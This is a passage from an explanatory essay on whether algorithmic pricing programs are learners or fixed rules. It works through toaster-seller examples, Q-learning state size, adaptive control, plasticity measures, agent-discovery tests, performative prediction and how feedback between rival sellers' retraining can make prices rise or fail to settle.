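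The conjecture concedes a good deal to the sceptic, since it amounts to saying that nobody else will find an absolute line either. The practical reply is better, and an experiment in the same paper gives it some support. The researchers ran Q-learning programs in a set of ten small grid worlds with different walls and rewards. At each step there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the current world would switch to another, and the programs could not see which world they were in. One program kept its learning rate at 0.1 and the other let it fade to zero. Over 250 runs, the program that kept learning earned a higher average reward. The researchers call this unsurprising, but it shows that "settled" and "still searching" can describe a real difference in performance when the basis is the one the designer used.

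Using the designers' own bases also classifies the toaster programs much as most people would expect. The designer of the bare rule chose among steps and floors, and the program keeps one combination of them as it runs. For a Q-learning program, the designer chose a form of price table, and the program moves from one table to another as it runs.

This answer is less useful to an outsider. A competition authority that has only a record of prices does not know which basis the designer had in mind, and many will fit the record. The researchers suggest in an appendix that there may be good reason to prefer the smallest basis that can reproduce the agents in question, but this does not help with the toaster programs. Six constant-price programs can reproduce any program that picks definite prices from 5 to 10. So can six programs that charge the rival's price plus 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, if the price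 list wraps around from 10 back to 5. No smaller basis will work, since each of the six prices must be available after every history. The two bases are therefore equally small, but whether a seller that always charges 9 counts as searching depends on which one is used.

### What the redescription leaves in place

The construction shows that learners and fixed rules are the same kind of mathematical object, so anything proved about all fixed rules with memory also holds for learning programs. If a statute defined a learner as software that "changes its own rule", someone could object that no software does this when fully described.

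Redescribing the learner as a fixed rule over a larger state space does not remove the causal route from profit to later prices. Profit is still an input to F, and it changes a part of z that affects later prices. The test with false profit figures therefore gives the same verdicts as before, and the feedback criterion remains a formal property of the larger rule, provided people agree on which signal is the score. Abel and colleagues' framework does not require learning rules to respond to a score. They may switch between members of a basis because of anything in the history, so a nightly reset can qualify.

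The construction is also useful only when someone can write down U. For a Q-learning program, U is a line of code. For the bare rule combined with an analyst who resets the floor every week, U would have to describe how the analyst reads the market, argues with a manager and takes holidays. One can insist that such a function exists, as Ashby would have, but nobody can produce it, and without it, the claim that the combined system follows one fixed rule does not help predict the floor.

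Finally, describing a learner as a fixed rule over a larger state space does not show how dangerous it is. Someone who argues that learning programs need no new oversight because they are only fixed rules is assuming that all fixed rules deserve the same treatment, however much state they carry, and the redescription gives no reason to believe that.

### How much larger the state becomes

Suppose two sellers each use a program that chooses among 15 prices and remembers only the last price each seller charged. A frozen policy then distinguishes 15 × 15 = 225 states. A Q-learning program needs an estimate for each of the 15 prices in each of those states, or 3,375 estimates. If the computer stores each estimate in 32 bits, the table takes up 108,000 bits and has 2 to the power of 108,000 possible configurations, a number with 32,512 digits.

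A tester who checks one price every two minutes can go through all 225 states of the frozen policy in seven and a half hours, but no one can check every configuration of the augmented state. So although the two kinds of program are exactly equivalent in theory, the exhaustive test that makes a small fixed rule reassuring cannot be applied to the large one.

The figure of 2 to the power of 108,000 overstates how many ways the program can behave at any one moment. Leaving exploration aside, only the highest estimate in each row affects the next price, so there are 15 to the power of 225 possible price tables, a number with 265 digits. Vast numbers of configurations therefore charge the same prices today. They may still diverge later, because a row whose two highest estimates are close will change sooner than a row where they are far apart.

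Hand-written programs can have a large state too. One that stored both sellers' prices for about 13,800 rounds would have as many configurations as the Q-table, and with prices set every two minutes it would collect them in 19 days. If the program only averaged those prices, a tester could mostly ignore the individual prices and check how it responds to different averages. A large state makes a program hard to test only if many differences in the state lead to different behaviour, as many do in the Q-table.

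An analyst can also inspect the larger rule. The table fits into 13.5 kilobytes, so a firm could email a copy. Because F never changes, the analyst can prove things about every configuration at once. For example, the program can never charge a price outside its list of 15. If it sells at most one toaster a round, with a cost of 4 and a top price of 10, its profit is at most 6 a round. With δ at 0.9, earning 6 in every round forever is worth 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60, so an estimate that starts at or below 60 can never rise above 60. The augmented state is useful here because it lets the analyst study a single formula instead of a program that keeps changing.

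Proofs like these rarely establish where prices will end up, which is what a regulator would want to know. That depends on how the rival replies, and if the rival is the same kind of Q-learning program, the two tables together hold 216,000 bits. The undecidability results do not strictly apply to such a pair, since real computers have finite memory. If the state includes their random-number generators and nothing outside influences them, the two programs must eventually return to an earlier configuration and repeat themselves from then on. In principle, running them for long enough would therefore show whether they ever settle. But the only guaranteed limit on the number of rounds this takes is the number of joint configurations, which is at least 2 to the power of 216,000.

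## The view that the difference is one of degree

If a learner and a fixed rule are the same kind of object but differ in how much state they carry, it is reasonable to stop sorting programs into two groups and ask how much each can change with experience. The difficulty is choosing what to measure. The scale could measure how fast a program's settings change, how much memory it needs, or, in a more recent proposal, how strongly its observations influence its actions. All three can be measured in principle, but they rank the toaster programs differently.

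### Speed of change

In *Adaptive Feedback Control*, Åström (1987) reviewed adaptive controllers as they were reaching the market and remarked that there was not yet a definition by which someone could inspect a regulator and decide whether it was adaptive. He proposed sorting a system's states by how fast they change and treating the slow ones as parameters.

Two toaster-pricing programs with similar update rules can differ greatly in how quickly old information loses weight. The running average of the rival's prices and the Q-learning update both give a weight of 0.1 to the newest item and 0.9 to everything older. In the running average, an old price loses half its weight after 6.6 updates, or about 13 minutes if the program updates every two minutes. A Q-learning program updates only one cell of its table per round. If the table has 1,000 cells and the program visits them evenly, it updates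 each cell once every 1,000 rounds, and an old estimate takes about nine days to lose half its weight. The running average therefore behaves like an ordinary state and the Q-table like a set of parameters, although real programs visit some cells far more often than others, so parts of the table change much faster than this.

When the analyst resets the bare rule's floor every week, the rule changes about as fast as the Q-table. This scale therefore places the two close together, although the feedback criterion puts them on opposite sides of the line. But the scale ignores what causes the change. A floor of 5 in summer and 6 in winter also changes slowly, and only the calendar changes it.

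The auto-tuner, a device Åström describes in *Adaptive Control* (1987), shows why the difference can seem to be one of degree. It runs with constant settings until an operator asks for a new tuning. It then makes the process oscillate briefly, calculates new settings from the oscillation and returns to normal operation. An auto-tuner used once a year is close to a fixed controller, one used every hour is close to an adaptive controller, and no frequency in between is an obvious place to divide them.

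### When the two speeds meet

Engineers like a system's parameters to change much more slowly than its states because this simplifies the mathematics. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 1989) explains a method called averaging, in which engineers treat the slow parameters as constant, work out how the fast states behave, and then use the states' average effect to calculate how the parameters drift. Without averaging, a system with only two states and four unknown parameters leads to a differential equation of order 10.

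The separation is usually an assumption, however. In the MIT rule, k sets the speed of adjustment, but Åström warned in 1987 that it is hard to guarantee slow changes by making k small. His 1989 analysis shows that, with a correct model of the process, the MIT rule is stable for small k, but for larger k it can be stable with an input of one frequency and unstable with another.

Slow adjustment is not always safe either. In another of Åström's examples, a controller with a slightly wrong model adjusts a single setting whose correct value is 1. Under the SPR rule, the setting settles at 21.5 when the input frequency is 3.9 and never settles when it is 4.1. Under the closely related MIT rule, it ends up near 1.06 in both cases. The speed of adaptation alone therefore doesn't predict where a program will end up.

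The small two-price program from the previous section has no separation between fast and slow changes. Its step size was 0.5, and its estimates changed in every round, as often as the price could. The estimates can't be identified as the parameters by their speed, so Åström's proposal doesn't settle whether the program is a learner, though most people would call it one.

In control theory, Åström describes an optimal controller that treats every unknown parameter as an additional state and keeps a joint probability distribution over all the states. Because it doesn't distinguish parameters from other states, it can handle parameters that change very quickly. In his simulation, a controller of this type had little difficulty even when the strength of the process's response varied tenfold and reversed its sign. The controller's design suggests that the division into parameters and states is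 an approximation, useful when one group changes much more slowly than the other. However, engineers can calculate the optimal controller only in very simple cases.

For two sellers, what matters is how fast each adapts relative to the other. A Q-learning program whose estimates lose half their weight in nine days can treat a rival that revises its rule once a year as fixed, and learn a good reply. It can't do this when the rival's estimates also lose half their weight in nine days. On the speed scale, co-adaptation becomes a problem as the ratio between the two speeds approaches one.

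### Amount of memory

Game theorists have an older way of grading strategies, associated with Ariel Rubinstein's 1986 work on repeated games, that counts the internal states a strategy needs. They treat a strategy as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a list of states, an action for each state and a rule that picks the next state from what the other player did. "Always charge 9" needs one state, and "charge 9 until the rival undercuts, then charge 5 forever" needs two. The bare rule needs five after its opening price, one for each price from 5 to 9. The rule that averages three prices needs up to 216, one for each combination of the rival's last three prices.

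*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar count to define when an agent has converged. It treats everything about the agent, including its weights and update rules, as part of the agent's state. It then considers the size of the smallest machine that could reproduce the agent's behaviour from now on, in every future that can still occur. The agent's behaviour has converged when that size can fall no further.

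In the price war between two bare rules, the seller that opens at 10 drops to 8 and 6 and then charges 5 forever. Reproducing its prices from the start takes four states, but reproducing them after it reaches 5 takes only one. So the bare rule converges in this sense, although it has learned nothing.

The minimum number of states eventually stops falling for every agent with finite memory, because it never rises and cannot go below one. The useful difference between agents is the number at which it stops. The 15-price Q-learning program from the previous section needs at most 225 states once it has frozen its table, but it may need vastly more if it never stops updating.

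Abel and colleagues also define convergence in performance. They compare the agent's expected future reward at different times when it is in the same internal state, and call the largest gap the *distortion*. If there is no gap, the agent's expected future reward changes only when its internal state does. Suppose a seller always charges 9, while its rival tries various prices for 100 days and then keeps one permanently. The seller's behaviour has converged from the first day, but its discounted future profits keep changing until day 100. The researchers prove that either kind of convergence can come first, so a program's behaviour may settle before its market does.

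Memory is an imperfect measure of learning. The number of states a program has measures how much of the past can affect its behaviour, but a program can have many states without using the past to improve. The previous section's 19-day price average, for example, has an astronomical number of states, yet hardly anyone would call it a learner.

### Sensitivity to experience

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure the influence of experience directly. They define an agent's *plasticity* as the *directed information* from its observations to its actions. Over a whole run, this is:

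I(O → A) = the sum over all periods i of I(O₁…Oᵢ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

Here Aᵢ is the agent's action in period i, such as the price it charges, and O₁…Oᵢ is everything it has observed so far. I(X ; Y | Z) is the amount, in bits, by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z. One bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Each term measures how much the agent's observations help predict its next action, beyond what its past actions already reveal.

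The full definition takes the highest score over a chosen set of environments. If the set contains only one environment, the result is that environment's score. The definition also allows separate time windows, so one can measure how January's observations influence June's prices.

Suppose a rival charges 6 or 9 on the toss of a fair coin for 100 periods. A copycat rule opens at 9 and then charges whatever the rival charged last. To someone who knows only the copycat's past prices, its next price is a coin toss, but someone who has also seen the rival's prices can predict it with certainty. Every period after the first adds 1 bit, for a total of 99. (If the copycat sees the rival's price before setting its own, it scores 100.)

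Suppose a learning seller charges 9 and makes a sale only when its rival also charges 9. After 51 periods, it counts its sales. If it sold in fewer than half of the periods, it drops its price to 6 for good. Otherwise, it stays at 9. Its price is uncertain only in period 52, when both prices are equally likely, so it scores 1 bit for the entire run.

| Seller | States needed at the start | Plasticity over 100 periods |
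|---|---|---|
| Always charges 9 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Copies the rival's last price | 2 | 99 bits |
| Counts its sales, then chooses a price for good | About 700 | 1 bit |

The 1-bit limit holds only if the seller fixes in advance the date on which it chooses. If it could drop its price to 6 at any time, depending on what it had seen, the date would carry information too, but the limit would rise only to about 6.7 bits. The copycat scores 99 bits, almost fifteen times as much. No program that sees the rival's prices one period late could score higher, because those prices contain no more information than that. If the two sellers are ranked by memory instead, the order is reversed.

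A learner can also score high. A Q-learning program that has learned to answer 6 and 9 with two different prices would score nearly as high as the copycat from then on, but its score would come from reacting to the rival, as the copycat's does. The measure captures responsiveness, and a fixed rule can be as responsive as any learner. Even the bare rule can score 2.32 bits a period against the most varied rival possible, close to the maximum of 2.58 for any program limited to the six prices from 5 to 10.

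Abel and colleagues proposed plasticity as a general measure of how far observations can shape an agent, not as a test for separating learners from rules. It gives sensible results for that purpose. An agent that acts only on a clock or on its own past actions has zero plasticity, so a nightly price reset alone does not give a program any.

Less intuitively, every agent scores zero in a deterministic environment. Two bare rules that undercut each other from 10 down to 5 have no plasticity by this measure, because each seller's prices could have been calculated beforehand. The researchers explain that an agent has nothing to react to in an environment that could not have gone differently. This is awkward for a competition authority, because two programs could score zero while visibly responding to each other.

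A follow-up paper, *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026), derives an equation for finding the policies with the most plasticity. It scores each action by its immediate plasticity and the plasticity it makes possible later. The equation is close to the 2025 definition but, as Lucas and Precup note, not identical. They prove that a fixed, deterministic lookup table can always achieve the maximum under this equation. In a test with two states and two actions, their method found a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity per step, out of a possible 1, and no *empowerment*, which is influence in the other direction, from actions to observations.

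They also gave an agent the choice between a room where it could move freely and one where every move took it to a random place. It headed for the random room. An agent can therefore raise its plasticity by seeking out noise, without necessarily learning anything.

### Attempts to separate learning from reacting

Using the separate time windows to look for lasting effects does not reliably distinguish learning from delay. If the windows cover the rival's first 40 prices and each seller's own prices from period 52 onwards, the copycat now scores zero because it responds only to the latest price, while the seller that counted its sales scores about half a bit. But a rule that copies the rival's price from 50 periods ago would score 39 bits.

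Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that measures how much observations influence an agent's choice of policy instead of its actions. If "copy the rival" is one of the available policies, the copycat never changes policy and scores zero, while the learner still scores 1 bit. But if the only available policies are "always charge 6" and "always charge 9", the copycat scores 99 again. The result depends on the chosen basis, as it did for continual learning.

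Csaky (2026) recommends a simpler remedy in *Artificial Agency Program*, a research agenda for curious agents. Since mere reaction can produce high directed information, he reports directed information alongside a measure of updating, such as how far the parameters moved or how many learning steps the agent took. The copycat would then have 99 bits of directed information and no updates. This is probably the most practical suggestion for somebody with access to the code, though they still have to decide which stored numbers count as parameters.

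Plasticity may be more useful for measuring influence between sellers. Abel and colleagues prove that when two agents interact, the plasticity of one equals the empowerment of the other, so the copycat's 99 bits of plasticity also measure the rival's influence over it. The rival tosses a coin whatever the copycat does, so it has no plasticity and the influence runs in only one direction. An assessor who found high scores in both directions would know that the sellers were responding to each other. But two fixed rules with some randomness could produce the same scores, so high scores would not establish co-adaptation.

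### What an assessor can do with a scale

A risk assessor can use these measures without deciding what to call a program. If the program's estimates lose half their weight in nine days, a test from last year is weak evidence of its present behaviour, and the assessor should repeat the test often. The number of states indicates how much a thorough test would have to cover. The assessor can use directed information to see whose prices are driving whose. None of these measures shows whether the program would have changed differently if its own prices had had different effects.

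The main objection is that a law usually has to specify who needs a licence or an audit, and every threshold on a scale is a choice. Suppose an authority regulates any pricing program whose stored values lose half their weight in under ten days. The Q-table, at nine days, is covered. If the firm halves the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.05, the figure rises to almost 19 days and the program is no longer covered, though it may well reach similar prices later. The running average, at 13 minutes, remains covered. A lower limit could exclude it, but that would be a second choice and would also exclude programs that learn very quickly.

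A threshold can be reasonable even though it involves choice. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is also a choice, and few people conclude from this that there is no difference between driving slowly and driving fast. But a speed limit is defensible because faster cars do more damage. The works that define these scales do not test whether prices rise or markets become less stable as programs score higher on them. Research has also found that simple pricing algorithms can raise prices, which is a reason to doubt that harm is closely related to a program's score on any of the scales.

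## The view that the whole loop of people and software adapts

Ashby accepted that a machine S can appear to reorganise itself if a second machine x is connected to it and alters it. Berrisford quotes his description of such a machine as "self-organizing within the whole S+x". Variant (e) of the toaster program fits this description, with the bare rule as S and the analyst who resets its floor every week as x. Someone who watches only the prices will see a rule that keeps changing.

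On the loop view, the people and software in a loop adapt together as one system. Two sellers co-adapt if each seller's loop changes how it responds because of how the other behaves. The change counts equally whether it comes from a line of code, an engineer who retrains a model or an analyst with a spreadsheet.

But the loop needs a boundary. If it contains everything that influences the floor, it contains the rival, and the market becomes a single system with nothing left to co-adapt with. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster came close to drawing the boundary this widely when he argued, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System*, that organisms organise themselves only together with their environments. A narrower boundary includes only those who can change the software. It excludes the rival, whose prices influence the analyst but who cannot edit the floor. This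 works less well when a firm automatically retrains its model on market data, because the rival's prices then directly affect the next version's weights.

### A test whose result depends on what it includes

The most precise support for the loop view comes from work on a different question, how to recognise an agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because its size would be the same if the pipe were wider. A firm passes if it would charge a different price after learning that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

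To turn the definition into an experiment, Kenton and colleagues draw a causal diagram in which each ordinary variable has a *mechanism node* that specifies how it depends on its causes. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares and chooses left or right. It lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanism nodes are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right.

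Going right wins the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). Suppose the experimenter lowers the chance that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, leaves the ice unchanged and repeats the game until the mouse has had time to learn of the change. Going right now wins only 30% of the time, so the mouse switches to going left. Its decision rule has responded to a change in another mechanism, so the experimenter draws an arrow between the two mechanism nodes.

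A second experiment tests why the mouse changes its rule when the cheese moves. The experimenter puts the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses, so its choice has no effect. A mouse that was choosing for the sake of the cheese now has no reason to change its rule. If the mouse stops changing its rule, Kenton and colleagues classify the choice as a decision and the cheese as what the decision is for.

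Whether a thermostat passes the test depends on where the experimenter draws the boundary. If someone replaces the heater with a cooling device, the existing thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails. But designers who knew about the replacement would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its designers passes. The same reasoning applies to a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. The policy will not generally change if its actions have different effects, but training in the altered environment would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but in general not the frozen policy. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

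The toaster programs also give different results when tested alone and with the people who adjust them. Suppose again that buyers begin to distrust cheap toasters. The bare rule fails alone because it keeps undercutting, but it passes together with its analyst if the analyst would notice the lost profit and raise the floor. The frozen network also fails alone, but passes together with a developer who would retrain it. The test with false profit figures would give the same results for the programs alone, but that test was applied only to the program, whereas here the experimenter has to choose whether to include the person.

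Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the diagram includes. In one of their examples, a learning program has an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates how good they are. A detailed diagram of the program shows two agents and a coarser one shows a single agent, and they regard both as accurate. But when a person and a robot share a goal, their procedure merges the two into one agent, which they count as an error to fix in later work. It would presumably also merge an analyst and a Q-learning program that both pursue the seller's profit. That result would come from a known flaw in the method, though a proponent of the loop view might welcome it.

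The test is also hard to run on a market. The experimenter has to change how buyers behave, wait until everyone has finished adjusting, and then record the new pricing rules. Two sellers may keep adjusting to each other indefinitely.

### Two analysts who each add 0.5

Suppose both sellers run the bare rule with a floor of 5. Each has an analyst who looks up the rival's price on Sunday night and sets next week's floor 0.5 above it. In the first week, the programs undercut each other until both charge 5. Both analysts see 5 and set a floor of 5.5. On Monday, undercutting would take each program down to 4, which is below its floor, so it charges 5.5 and stays there. The following Sunday, both analysts see 5.5 and set a floor of 6.

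| Week | Floors if both analysts do this (A, B) | Floors if only A's analyst does (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 2 | 5.5, 5.5 | 5.5, 5 |
| 3 | 6, 6 | 5.5, 5 |
| 4 | 6.5, 6.5 | 5.5, 5 |

Neither program updates anything, but both sellers' prices rise by 0.5 a week and reach 10 after ten weeks. When only A's analyst retunes, A's floor rises once and then stops, because B ends every week at 5. So the continuing rise depends on both loops, and each analyst could truthfully describe it as a response to the other seller.

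Now suppose a programmer moves the analysts' instruction into the code, so that each program looks up the rival's price on Sunday night and resets its own floor. Prices follow the same path as before. Both programs have now become learners under the ordinary definition, because each changes its own parameter in response to experience with its rival, but not under the feedback criterion, because neither uses its own profit. A proponent of the loop view sees this disagreement as a reason to ignore the boundary of the program. Buyers pay the same prices in either case, so a classification meant to identify risky markets should treat the two cases alike.

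That is persuasive about the prices already charged, but the two arrangements may differ in what they would do next. If buyers stopped buying at 8, the analysts might abandon their instruction, while the code would continue to 9, 10 and beyond. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, analysts who would stop when the instruction lost money pass, and the code by itself fails. Analysts who would follow the instruction whatever happened also fail, so it isn't enough for the loop to contain a person. The price record from the first four weeks would be the same in all three cases.

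### Retraining as a learning rule

Engineers who periodically retrain a model are in much the same position as the two analysts. Behdin and colleagues count both periodic retraining and continual learning as learning rules, roughly in Abel and colleagues' sense of the term, and distinguish them by what triggers an update. People usually trigger retraining when performance falls below a level they consider acceptable, whereas a continual learner itself determines when and how it updates.

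Behdin and colleagues think the trigger matters because when people control the updates, they limit them to what people know. Behdin and colleagues would like the system to learn for itself when an update is worthwhile. This argument is about performance and gives no reason to think that two retrained systems cannot adapt to each other.

The figures for Cursor Tab show that a tool can be retrained every 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so each cycle covers roughly 25 to 33 million. The training method requires short cycles because it needs data from the version currently in use, and that data goes stale once the parameters change. The tool ended up making 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

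The ride-hailing company Lyft matches riders with drivers hundreds of millions of times a year. Ride-matching systems typically kept a fixed policy while in use, and engineers recalibrated them offline. In 2021 Lyft deployed a system that updates its value estimates from the results of its matches as they come in. Each match also moves a driver to another part of the city, so the system's decisions change which matches are possible next. Behdin and colleagues report that drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, worth more than $30 million in annual revenue.

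People were still part of Lyft's loop. The system's developers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and before the global launch they ran switchback experiments, which alternate between the old and new policies to measure the difference. A classification based on the running program draws a sharp line between Lyft's new system and one that engineers recalibrate every night. On the loop view, both companies adapt to their cities, but at different speeds.

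### When repeated retraining settles

If retraining is a kind of learning, the learner can change its own data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the thing they predict. In its example, a bank predicts whether applicants will default on a loan and charges high interest to those it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. When the bank retrains on the new data, it gets a new model, which changes the data again.

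Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the bank uses that model. Retraining is then a repeated step:

next θ = the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(current θ)

The loss is a measure of the model's error. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for suitably well-behaved losses, this process settles on a single model from any starting point if

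ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data distribution can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. The shift is measured by the *earth mover's distance*, which is the smallest total of probability moved, multiplied by how far it travels, that turns one distribution into the other. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum. With a high γ, the best model moves less when the data shifts. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ, so the models converge if that number is below 1.

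Suppose the bank predicts one default rate for everybody and measures its error by the squared difference, so γ and β are both 2. The condition is then that ε is below 1. If the true default rate is 4% plus half the rate the bank predicts, ε is 0.5. A bank that first predicts 4% observes 6%. It retrains and predicts 6%, observes 7%, then predicts 7% and observes 7.5%. The predictions approach 8%, where retraining changes nothing. If the true rate were 4% plus the whole predicted rate, the bank would predict 4%, 8%, 12% and so on, and would always be 4 points too low.

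Perdomo and colleagues call a model that retraining leaves unchanged *performatively stable*, and point out that it need not be the best model available. In the loan example, a bank that always predicted 0% would see 4% of borrowers default, for an average squared error of 0.04, compared with about 0.074 at the stable prediction of 8%. Repeated retraining leads the bank away from that outcome because it fits each new model to the existing data without accounting for how the model will affect defaults.

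Retraining can also fail to settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), describes a navigation app that recommends the fastest road out of a concert. If enough drivers follow the advice, that road is no longer the fastest. An abstract example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper fits this case. If the model's prediction of congestion is below one half, everybody takes the road and it jams; otherwise nobody takes it and it stays clear. If the company retrains the model after each concert, its predictions will alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely, although its parameters never change while drivers are using it.

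This supports the loop view, because a sequence of frozen models can have dynamics that a test of any single model would miss. But the basic theory covers only half of co-adaptation. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, the theory's environment has no memory and reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Borrowers and drivers may respond this consistently, but a rival firm retraining its own model will not. The convergence condition also requires a loss with a single, definite minimum, which large neural networks generally lack.

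### Explaining outcomes by roles

Other writers have extended the idea from one firm's software to whole societies. Andrew Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is the cause. Critch's definition, reproduced in an announcement by Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group*, says that these processes are "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts of the process". Wars and economies are the obvious examples. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, wrote under the username tkgilbert that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain such outcomes better than the particular agents who fill them.

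The rising toaster price is agent-agnostic in this sense because either seller can replace its analyst with a new employee or a scheduled piece of code, and the price still goes up by 0.5 a week. But the increase is not very robust. If A's analyst stops in week 4, when both floors are at 6.5, B's floor goes up once more to 7 and then stays there. Critch is concerned with processes that would continue because somebody else takes over the role. In a market, a firm that refuses to follow the pattern might lose business to one that does. The toaster example has no such pressure, and one would have to show that a real market has it before calling its price increases robust.

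Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Machine behaviour* (2019) that scientists cannot fully understand what algorithms do without also studying the social environments in which the algorithms operate, much as biologists study animals in their habitats. They deliberately use the term "AI agents" for both simple and complex decision-making algorithms. In a passage quoted in Strategic Finance's *Understanding Machine Behavior*, they say that machines alter human behaviour while people shape machines, both by engineering them directly and by supplying their training data.

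They borrow four questions from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen: how a behaviour works, what it is for, how it develops in an individual and how it evolved. In the toaster market, the answer to the first question is the undercutting rule, which is the same in week 1 and week 4. An investigator would find the analysts only by asking how the behaviour developed, and could not explain the floor of 6.5 from the code alone.

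More recent work treats people and machines as members of the same system. In *A new sociology of humans and machines*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) review research on groups of multiple people and machines, and conclude that one cannot deduce the collective outcome from the behaviour of the people or the machines alone. The toaster example is consistent with this conclusion, because the rule alone stays at 5, and an analyst's instruction to add 0.5 has no effect on prices until a program applies it.

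### Whether every technology adapts in this sense

A sceptic can reply that shopkeepers were revising printed price lists in response to each other's prices long before computers. If two of them had each charged 0.5 more than the other's last price every week, their prices would also have gone 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5. People revise railway timetables, fertiliser recipes and football tactics in response to what others do. If all of these count as adaptive, the loop view cannot explain why adaptive AI should pose a risk that older technology did not, and that claimed difference in risk was the reason for drawing the line. Rahwan and colleagues' broad use of "AI agents", which covers both simple and complex algorithms, makes the problem more obvious.

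A proponent can accept all this and say that loops differ in ways that matter, most obviously in speed. The analysts need ten weeks to raise the price from 5 to 10. If code runs their instruction every two minutes, the same ten steps take 20 minutes, and prices may have doubled before anybody at either firm looks. Cursor Tab's cycle of under two hours is also far shorter than the months most developers of large language models leave between releases. But the program that adds 0.5 every two minutes never checks whether its prices are profitable, so by the feedback criterion it isn't a learner. Speed therefore separates automatic from manual updating, which is a different distinction from the one between learners and fixed rules.

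A second difference is who can halt the loop. When an analyst sets the floor by hand each Sunday, the rise stops if the analyst does nothing, but once the instruction is in the code, the rise continues unless somebody steps in. Behdin and colleagues recommend that firms monitor continually learning systems while they run and keep a fallback policy ready in case one behaves unexpectedly. This helps when the unexpected behaviour hurts the firm itself. In the toaster market, either seller could halt the rise alone, but both are earning more on every toaster, and the buyers who pay the higher prices have no way to stop it.

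The third difference, how tightly the loops are coupled, has the best theory behind it. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) analyses several learners who all predict an outcome that their predictions jointly influence, such as hedge funds whose trades move the prices they are forecasting. If the learners update slowly enough, they settle on predictions that are both stable and optimal. But at any fixed speed of updating, a large enough combined influence can produce chaos, where tiny initial differences lead to very different paths. Adding more learners can therefore destabilise a market even if each one updates as slowly as before. This kind of chaos does not require co-adaptation, because a single learner with enough influence can also produce it.

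Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, represent who influences whom in a table called the reflexivity matrix. Its entries bound how far one agent's newly deployed model can move another agent's best response. From the table they calculate a single number, the *spectral radius*, roughly the factor by which a disturbance grows each time it passes through the network. If it is below 1 and each agent's loss has enough curvature, repeated retraining converges from any starting point. Above 1 there is no general guarantee of convergence, and they construct cases in which every learner that relies on local information keeps accumulating losses for a long period.

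For two sellers who respond only to each other, the spectral radius is the square root of a × b, where a is how much A's floor moves for every 1 that B's price moves, and b is how much B's floor moves for every 1 that A's price moves. The analysts who add 0.5 each follow the rival's price one for one, so the spectral radius is exactly 1 and prices never settle. If B's analyst ignores A, the spectral radius is 0 and A's floor stops at 5.5. If both analysts set the floor at 3 plus half the rival's price, it is 0.5, and the floors go 5, 5.5, 5.75, 5.875 and approach 6. The theorem assumes loss minimisation, which the analysts are not doing, but the arithmetic of their floors is the same.

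The structure of the network matters as well as the strength of each link. If 100 firms form a ring and each responds only to the next one, with a strength of 0.5, the spectral radius is 0.5 and they settle. An earlier measure, which combines all the influences regardless of arrangement, gives 5 for the same ring and so cannot guarantee that the firms settle.

Coupling is the most useful reply to the sceptic because it can distinguish between markets that use identical software. It still doesn't single out learning programs, since the table has the same entries whether a person or a program makes the update. It also measures stability, and a stable market can have high prices. If both analysts set the floor at 1 plus 0.9 times the rival's price, the spectral radius is 0.9 and the market settles, but at a price of 10. An outsider would have to know how strongly each firm, including its staff,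 responds to the other to calculate even this.

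## Are models with frozen weights still learners?

Some frozen networks adapt only when somebody retrains them, but others can adapt without retraining, contrary to the loop view. The toaster program in (c) could be either kind, depending on what information it keeps from one price to the next.

If the network's only input is the rival's last price, its output for a price of 8 never changes, and a table of six entries could replace it. The deployed program is a fixed rule, however elaborate its training was.

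Suppose the network also receives its own profit after each sale, and keeps a list of numbers that it updates at every step and reads at the next. Its weights are still frozen, but its answer to 8 can now depend on everything that has happened since it started. Such a network can be a learner by the feedback criterion, depending on what its weights do with the profit figures.

### A learning procedure stored in fixed weights

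In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained networks to use their rewards in this way. Their network is recurrent, so it passes a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, from each step to the next. At every step it receives the current situation, its last action, the reward and a signal marking the end of an episode. During training, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights over many practice problems. The network plays several episodes of each problem and keeps its hidden state between them, but the state resets when the problem changes.

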